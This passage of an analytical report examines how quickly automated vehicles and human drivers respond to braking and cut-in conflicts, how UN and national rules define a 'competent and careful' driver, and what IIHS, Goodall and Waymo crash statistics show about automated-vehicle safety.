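Both assume that the leader might brake at 7 metres per second squared. At the safe distance the follower could stop by braking comfortably, at 4 metres per second squared, with 2 metres to spare. At the unsafe distance it would need 6, the hardest this driver ever brakes. The risk score is:

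risk = (safe distance + 2 − gap) ÷ (safe distance − unsafe distance)

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared times the score. A second score, based on the current difference in speed, covers imminent collisions. When this second score is above 0, the driver brakes at 4 to 6 metres per second squared.

When both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the risk score is above 0 at any gap shorter than 40.4 metres, or about two seconds. If the follower is exactly 40.4 metres back when the leader starts to brake at 5 metres per second squared, the score corresponds to braking of 1.6 metres per second squared after half a second and 3.2 after one second. Each level takes effect 0.75 seconds later because of the reaction time.

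At the 30-metre gap of the earlier example, the score is already 0.56 while both cars are travelling at the same speed. The formula would have the driver slow at 2.2 metres per second squared before the lead car changes speed, which gives a negative response time. This driver is careful mostly in the gap it keeps, so a tester who starts the simulation at a short gap is testing a situation the driver would have tried to avoid.

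In cut-ins, the model also includes a check on sideways movement, under which the driver responds if the other car is moving towards the driver's lane and would reach it before the driver could get past.

### A fixed delay beside the SHRP2 formula

The SHRP2 formula gives a response time of 0.63 seconds plus 0.47 seconds for each second of ramp-up. This equals the first model's 1.15 seconds when ramp-up lasts about 1.1 seconds.

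| Ramp-up time (s) | SHRP2 formula (s) | First model (s) | First model compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.15 | 0.52 s slower |
| 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | same |
| 2.2 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 0.51 s quicker |

The fixed delay is therefore lenient in sudden conflicts, where people respond fastest and have the least room. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 10 metres further in the extra 0.52 seconds before braking starts, so the standard treats some conflicts that an attentive person would survive as unpreventable. In conflicts that build up slowly, the standard requires a faster response than the average attentive person's.

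But the table compares the two response times as if they started at the same moment. The formula's response time starts at the first surprising evidence, often the leader's brake lights, while the first model's starts only when the leader is slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared. If the leader increases its braking gradually, the first model loses its advantage.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, 25 metres apart. The leader's brake lights come on unexpectedly, and its deceleration increases by 5 metres per second squared each second until it reaches 8. The ramp-up time is 2.0 seconds, so the formula gives a response 1.57 seconds after the lights. The first model starts measuring response time only one second after the lights, so its driver responds after 2.15 seconds. That is almost 0.6 seconds slower, although the table suggests the first model should be about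 0.4 seconds quicker. If the leader braked hard at once, most of this difference in starting points would disappear, so which model responds sooner depends on how the leader's braking builds up as well as on the gap.

### Replaying 38 cut-ins with both models

In a 2025 study, Olleja and colleagues tested the models against real emergencies. They chose cut-ins because SHRP2 has many of them and because researchers know less about how drivers respond to them than to a braking vehicle ahead. They started with 51 of the 209 events reviewed in an earlier student project. The project had excluded events in which the driver steered instead of braking, was distracted or faced no real danger. Olleja and colleagues excluded another 13 because the video was poor or the start of braking was unclear, which left 38 near-crashes.

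They then replayed each conflict with each model in turn. With no response at all, 24 of the 38 conflicts ended in a crash.

| Result in 38 near-crashes | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the person | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

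The first model crashed in three of the 24 conflicts that needed a response (13%). With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 32%. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because another careful person might have crashed in one or two of these conflicts.

The difference in timing is stronger evidence. Because SHRP2's triggers favour late braking, the first model probably responded later than drivers who were themselves late. The same selection makes the Fuzzy Safety Model look earlier than it would beside typical drivers. The definition of the human response has the opposite effect, making the models look later. Olleja and colleagues counted a deceleration of just 0.2 metres per second squared as a response. A driver can produce that by easing off the accelerator, so some of the human times may include a cautious lift of the foot before the actual braking.

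The first model responded late because it does not account for how fast the other car is moving sideways. In 1.15 seconds, a car that drifts at 0.5 metres per second moves about 0.6 metres, while one that swerves at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.7 metres and is probably already in the lane. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast. Sixty-three percent of the people had begun to slow while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35% of the first model's responses.

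The Fuzzy Safety Model had the opposite problem. It responded more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues note that in its developers' earlier tests on recordings of everyday motorway traffic, it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. The regulation describes a driver who anticipates, and such a driver should respond earlier than people who ended up in a near-crash, but this is a weak defence of braking for a car that is only wandering within its lane.

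Both errors matter for approval. A system that matches the first model could crash where attentive people do not. The Fuzzy Safety Model might avoid a crash only because it had slowed for a harmless drift seconds earlier, and passing the test would then require more than a careful person could do. The three crash events are also unpreventable under the first model but preventable under the second. Because the annex allows guidance from either, the choice of model can determine whether a system had a duty to avoid the crash.

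Olleja and colleagues propose adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the other car's sideways speed or the time until it enters the lane. They also suggest thresholds based on how close other vehicles can come before people feel uncomfortable, and recommend considering the surprise-based approach behind NIEON. They want developers to test any regulatory model on crashes and near-crashes as well as ordinary driving, and to consider steering. They leave open whether regulations should contain human models.

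### What the cut-ins imply for a braking leader

Only part of this applies to rear-end conflicts. When the vehicle ahead brakes, the following driver doesn't have to judge whether a car is changing lanes, so the 0.375-metre zone and the Fuzzy Safety Model's sensitivity to sideways drift have no effect. The results therefore can't show whether either model brakes too early or too late in that scenario.

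The objection to the first model's fixed delay also applies to rear-end conflicts. The model responds 1.15 seconds after a threshold is reached, however fast the situation is getting worse, and the evidence that people respond sooner in urgent conflicts is stronger for braking leaders than for cut-ins. The threshold of 5 metres per second squared could also make the response late, as the lane position did. The Fuzzy Safety Model does account for urgency behind a leader, since its score rises as the leader slows. Its early braking at gaps that many people keep in ordinary traffic is more doubtful.

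A direct test would replay SHRP2 near-crashes in which the lead vehicle braked, with each model in turn driving the following car. Olleja and colleagues worked from open-source versions of both models, so any group with access to the recordings could run this test.

### The law in late 2026

The new global rules for ADS drop the prescribed model driver and keep only the phrase "competent and careful". The UN forum approved them on 24 June 2026 as two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

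Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a treaty notice of 30 July. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to make compliance a condition for selling cars of Level 3 and above. The technical regulation, by contrast, is binding only in countries that write it into their own rules.

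A draft guidance document covers what "competent and careful" means in practice. In May 2026 the UK proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, including national differences (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The same source summarises a revised proposal, which describes the phrase as a general concept that applies to any technology. Under this proposal, manufacturers may use a reference driver, compare their system's behaviour with data on how people drive, or combine the two, and no approach is preferred in advance. They should also select and interpret their data on human drivers appropriately. The guidance may be adopted in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

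Under such guidance, one manufacturer could rely on ReD, another on the Fuzzy Safety Model and a third on crash rates. This avoids writing a flawed delay like the first model's into law. However, two approved systems may have passed quite different tests, and the approval authority has to judge whether each manufacturer's reference driver responds slowly enough to be realistic and quickly enough to be considered careful.

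The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act does not specify a response time or a driver model.

In the EU, separate rules already apply to fully automated vehicles such as shuttles in a predefined area. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. That definition does not require the human driver to be careful, so it could set a lower bar than the UN phrase.

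The United States co-sponsored the technical regulation but has to decide whether to adopt any of it. In January 2026, before the vote, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments to help form the government's position. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asks whether the requirements are feasible, whether they conflict with US safety standards and how they would affect innovation. A country that cannot adopt the regulation has to notify the UN forum in writing and give the reason. The regulation itself places no response-time requirement on US manufacturers. Even if NHTSA adopted it unchanged, they would have to meet a standard described in words rather than a numerical response time.

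| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Response time | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | 1.15 s and 0.75 s in the two models, as guidance; 0.35 s implied in the binding cut-in rule | Two |
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | None | None, only a phrase |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Each country decides whether to adopt it | None | None, only a phrase |
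| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted | None | None, only a phrase |

The global rules may still become more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

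## Whether a faster response means fewer crashes

A manufacturer may be able to show that its system responds sooner than a reference driver, but the people who share the road with it care whether it crashes less. The step from "responds sooner" to "crashes less" needs three premises:

- An earlier response prevents a collision or makes it milder.
- The system gets into no more conflicts than people do.
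- The system's own braking causes no new collisions.

Simple mechanics supports the premise about earlier responses and shows how much a given time saving helps. A system's response time doesn't show whether it gets into more conflicts or causes collisions by braking.

### How much an earlier response is worth

Suppose two cars travel at the same speed v and both brake at the same rate b. The leader stops after v² ÷ 2b. The follower covers v × response time before it starts to slow, and then needs the same v² ÷ 2b to stop. It avoids the leader if:

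gap + v² ÷ 2b ≥ v × response time + v² ÷ 2b

The stopping distances cancel, and dividing by v leaves:

time gap ≥ response time

A driver who follows at 1.5 seconds therefore has 1.5 seconds to respond, at any speed and however hard the two cars brake. A driver who responds later than that runs out of road by a distance of v × response time − gap. If the leader has already stopped, the follower hits it at:

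impact speed = √(2 × b × missing distance)

The table applies this to the earlier conflict, in which both cars travel at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and brake at 5 metres per second squared.

| Response time (s) | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | stops 8 m behind the leader |
| 1.5 | stops just as the bumpers meet |
| 1.6 | hits the leader at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) |
| 1.8 | hits it at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) |
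| 2.0 | hits it at 10 m/s (36 km/h) |

Responding a tenth of a second later turns a stop without damage into an impact at 16 km/h, while a further delay of 0.4 seconds adds only 20 km/h to the impact speed. Improving a system's response time from 1.1 to 0.6 seconds avoids no additional collision here. A faster response therefore helps mainly in conflicts where the time gap is about as long as the response time.

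The simple rule also assumes that both vehicles brake equally hard. If the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the follower manages only 6, the follower needs 8.3 metres more to stop from 20 metres per second, the same extra distance as responding 0.42 seconds later. At 30 metres per second, this difference in braking is equivalent to a delay of 0.63 seconds. A system that responds half a second sooner than a person but brakes that much more weakly would therefore stop in slightly less distance than the person at 20 metres per second, and in more distance at 30.

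In the inequality, a longer gap can fully make up for a slower response. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds to respond and follows at 40 metres stops 8 metres behind the leader, as does one who takes 1.1 seconds and follows at 30 metres. People benefit less than this from a longer gap, because looming builds up later and they respond later. The SHRP2 formula gives a response time of about 1.9 seconds at 40 metres, which is slightly beyond the range of its data, so the person stops about 2 metres behind the leader instead of hitting it, as they would at 30 metres. The extra 10 metres of gap add only about 4 metres of margin. A system with radar keeps nearly all 10, because its response time depends much less on the gap.

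When the vehicle ahead is already stationary, the distance available for stopping is the distance at which the driver notices it, rather than the following gap. At 20 metres per second, a driver who brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, plus 20 metres for each second of response time. Noticing the vehicle 10 metres further away therefore makes up for a response that is half a second slower.

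### Staying out of conflicts

The number of crashes depends on how many conflicts a driver gets into as well as on how they end:

crashes per million miles = conflicts per million miles × share of conflicts that end in a crash

Response time affects only the share of conflicts that end in a crash. Suppose people get into 50 rear-end conflicts per million miles and crash in 1% of them, or 0.5 crashes per million miles. One automated system responds faster and crashes in only 0.5% of its conflicts, but it follows closely and gets into 150 conflicts over the same distance, so it has 0.75 crashes. Another responds no faster than people and also crashes in 1% of its conflicts, but it keeps long gaps and gets into only 10, so it has 0.1 crashes.

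In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's system never needed urgent braking or steering when it replaced the drivers who had started the conflicts, so fast emergency responses contributed nothing in those cases.

Avoiding conflicts also changes the mix of those that remain. Suppose human drivers have 50 conflicts, 40 because they follow too closely and ten because someone else does something sudden. A careful system that prevents the 40 still meets the ten. Its average response time then comes only from abrupt conflicts, while the human average comes from all 50. People respond faster in abrupt conflicts, so comparing the two averages makes the system look faster relative to people than it is.

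### Braking for nothing

A developer can nearly always make a system respond faster by having it brake on less evidence. Suppose a sensor scans ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one scan out of 1,000. A system that acts on a single report brakes unnecessarily every 100 seconds on average. If it waits for three reports in a row, and the errors are independent, it brakes unnecessarily about once in three years of continuous driving and responds only 0.2 seconds later. Real errors are not independent, because steam or a reflection can cause false reports in scan after scan, so the system may need a longer wait or confirmation from another kind of sensor.

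Needless braking has no response time because there is no hazard to mark the stimulus onset, so it isn't included in the average. Two systems with the same average response time can therefore differ greatly in how often they brake needlessly.

This braking has reportedly injured test drivers. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch review of records from the US workplace-safety agency. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked without explanation. In at least two other cases the car braked hard for no clear reason. Test drivers at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. Some of the sudden stops happened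 because the system shut itself down after an internal fault.

SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports a total of at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few relative to the millions of miles its fleet had driven. Neither company's reply shows how often its cars brake unnecessarily. There is also no comparable rate for human drivers, because people rarely report straining their neck in their own car. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same records, none of the injuries came from a collision, so crash statistics omit them.

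Needless braking also creates a new conflict in which the automated car is the lead vehicle. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024 after two reports of motorcycles hitting its vehicles from behind when the cars braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and NHTSA closed the investigation after the software update, according to 凤凰网.

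A fast response to a real hazard can protect the driver behind, because it allows gentler braking. In the 30-metre example, a system that responds in 0.5 seconds can stop in time by braking at 3.3 metres per second squared, while a person who takes 1.6 seconds has to brake at 5.3. Suppose another driver follows 30 metres further back and responds as the SHRP2 formula predicts. That driver has to brake at about 3.8 metres per second squared behind the system and about 5.5 behind the person. But if the system responds early and then brakes at 8, the driver behind has to brake at about 7.1, which is harder than behind the person who responded later.

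### How often other vehicles hit automated ones

Early automated test fleets had a poor record of being struck from behind. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) compares the crash and mileage reports that developers must file in California, up to March 2020, with SHRP2 data on human drivers, reweighted by age to match US licence holders. Both sources include contacts too slight for a police report.

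| Vehicles hit from behind | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, all developers | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Automated, Waymo (mostly suburban Mountain View) | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Automated, Cruise (mostly central San Francisco) | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

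Across all roads, other vehicles hit automated cars almost five times as often as they hit human-driven cars. But developers tested mostly in busy places, where human-driven cars are also hit more often. Compared with human-driven cars in business and industrial areas, Waymo's rate is only about a third higher. Waymo's rate of 10.4 is above the human interval's upper limit of 9.4, although Goodall writes that it lies within that interval. The two intervals overlap, and in a rough test the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

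Even in urban areas, the rate for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was more than six times the human rate. That human rate is based on only about five crashes, and Goodall notes that central San Francisco is denser than most places SHRP2 counted as urban. He therefore can't rule out that the surroundings account for the whole difference.

Goodall also separated moving cars from stopped cars. Moving automated cars had 8.4 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 6.5 for human drivers in business areas, which is not a significant difference. When stopped, automated cars had 8.9 and human drivers had 1.8. He concludes that when and where the automated cars stop, such as a full stop before turning right at a red light, is a more likely cause than how hard they brake.

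This is plausible, but the two categories do not separate the causes cleanly. In the worked example with a 1.6-second response, the leader has been stationary for 0.7 seconds when the follower hits it, so a car that brakes abruptly can be recorded as stopped. Goodall also points out that most of the crashes were slow and did little damage. Many minor crashes may be preferable to a few severe ones.

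### The insurance institute's crash rates

Crash rates for cars without a driver on board have since become available. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covering July 2021 to December 2024.

The main difficulty was that companies have to report scrapes to NHTSA that nobody would report to the police. People also fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 records, leaving 977 incidents, and then excluded those on private land, those with a person driving and those that weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors.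 Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

They judged 159 to be definitely or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo was the only company that published its mileage, about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers compared its crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways for both. They calculated the expected numbers below by multiplying the human crash rate by Waymo's mileage.

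| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Vehicle behind hit the Waymo car | 13 | 22 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| All crashes | 64 | 203 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

The two rear-end rows cover two-vehicle crashes in which one vehicle hits the other, so the human rates for hitting and being hit are equal. The 91% reduction is based on few crashes, but it would still be 86% if the researchers had wrongly left out one crash of this type. The 40% reduction is much weaker evidence because its interval includes zero.

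Goodall counted every contact, while the institute's researchers counted only those that people would normally report. These figures therefore don't mean that other drivers have become dozens of times less likely to run into a Waymo car since his study.

Teoh and colleagues think their main limitation is probably the subjective judgement of whether a crash was reportable. They checked these judgements against the companies' records, which showed police involvement in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. The judgements therefore have some validity. The researchers also counted every doubtful crash against Waymo, which made the comparison less favourable to it.

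Differences in where the cars drove are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. If Waymo drove mostly on slow streets, that may explain part of its advantage. The researchers could not test this because they did not have mileage by speed limit.

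Critics have also questioned the human benchmark and the crash data. Streetsblog (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, calls the human safety bar far too low and suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain why the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that the data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than those on human drivers. The institute's researchers agree that the bar is low and the data are poor. They write that a lower crash rate than people's does not make a system "safe", because the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

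### Waymo's own figures by crash type

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026. The company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where its cars operate.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
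| Sideways contact between vehicles | 12 | 68 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction of any type for which Waymo gives a percentage. The row combines crashes where the Waymo car hit another vehicle with crashes where another vehicle hit it. If the institute's ratio of 13 to 2 also held for injury crashes, other vehicles would have hit the Waymo car in about 76 of the 88 crashes, and the Waymo car would have hit the vehicle ahead in about 12. The expected number is 85 for each group. This rough split suggests that Waymo's cars do very well at avoiding the vehicle ahead and are only slightly better than people at avoiding being hit from behind.

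The 48% also depends on a correction: Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police and raises the human figure to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 23%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed. There were 34 of these against an expected 57, a reduction of 41%, so the true effect is probably not much smaller than Waymo's figure.

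The lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has told a US Senate committee that rear-end impacts make up about 80% of Waymo's crashes but only about 30% of human crashes, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. This share is a poor measure of danger. In Waymo's injury figures, front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the total, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, yet Waymo has only about half as many of them per mile as human drivers do. Their share is high because the gap between Waymo and human drivers is even larger for other types of crash.

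The group's other objection, that 45% of the crashes involved a car without passengers, is stronger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so injury rates fall even if the driving is no better. In the institute's data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. The objection applies less to the institute's 91% figure, which includes crashes without injuries.

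### Why crash rates do not isolate response time

A system could achieve the whole reduction without responding any faster than an attentive person. Inattention contributed to 78% of all crashes in the 100-car study. If that share held for crashes into the vehicle ahead, and if attention would have prevented all the crashes that inattention contributed to, a system that never looked away would have 78% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, which is within the institute's interval of 63% to 98%. Some inattentive drivers would have crashed anyway, so attention alone would prevent less than 78%, but longer gaps and lower speeds could make up the difference.

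Other drivers also affect the crash rate. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many of them involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

To find out how much response time contributes, researchers would need data that crash rates per mile don't include: the number of conflicts per million miles, and the gap, response time and outcome of each, for both people and the system on the same roads. They could then check whether crashes are rarer when the system responds sooner at the same gap and speed.

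### Why response times do not replace crash rates

Response times leave out conflicts that the system never detected, needless braking, conflicts that a longer gap would have prevented, and most crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. A crash rate includes all of these except needless braking that ends without contact. It also doesn't depend on when an analyst starts timing the response.

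The rate of rear-end crashes takes a very long time to measure. In the institute's data, human drivers hit the vehicle ahead 0.43 times per million miles. A system that did so 20% less often would have to drive about 180 million miles to have a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months that Understanding AI reviewed, so even its fleet would need about a year.

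A difference in deaths takes even longer to detect. The institute's study recorded no fatal Waymo crash, but human drivers on the same kinds of road had only about one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of driving Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

Developers change their software much more often than once a year, so the miles used to calculate a crash rate were mostly driven by versions no longer in use. Response times in replayed conflicts can show within days that an update has made a system slower to brake. But a faster response does not prove that the update has made the system safer, because the new version may also follow more closely or brake unnecessarily more often.
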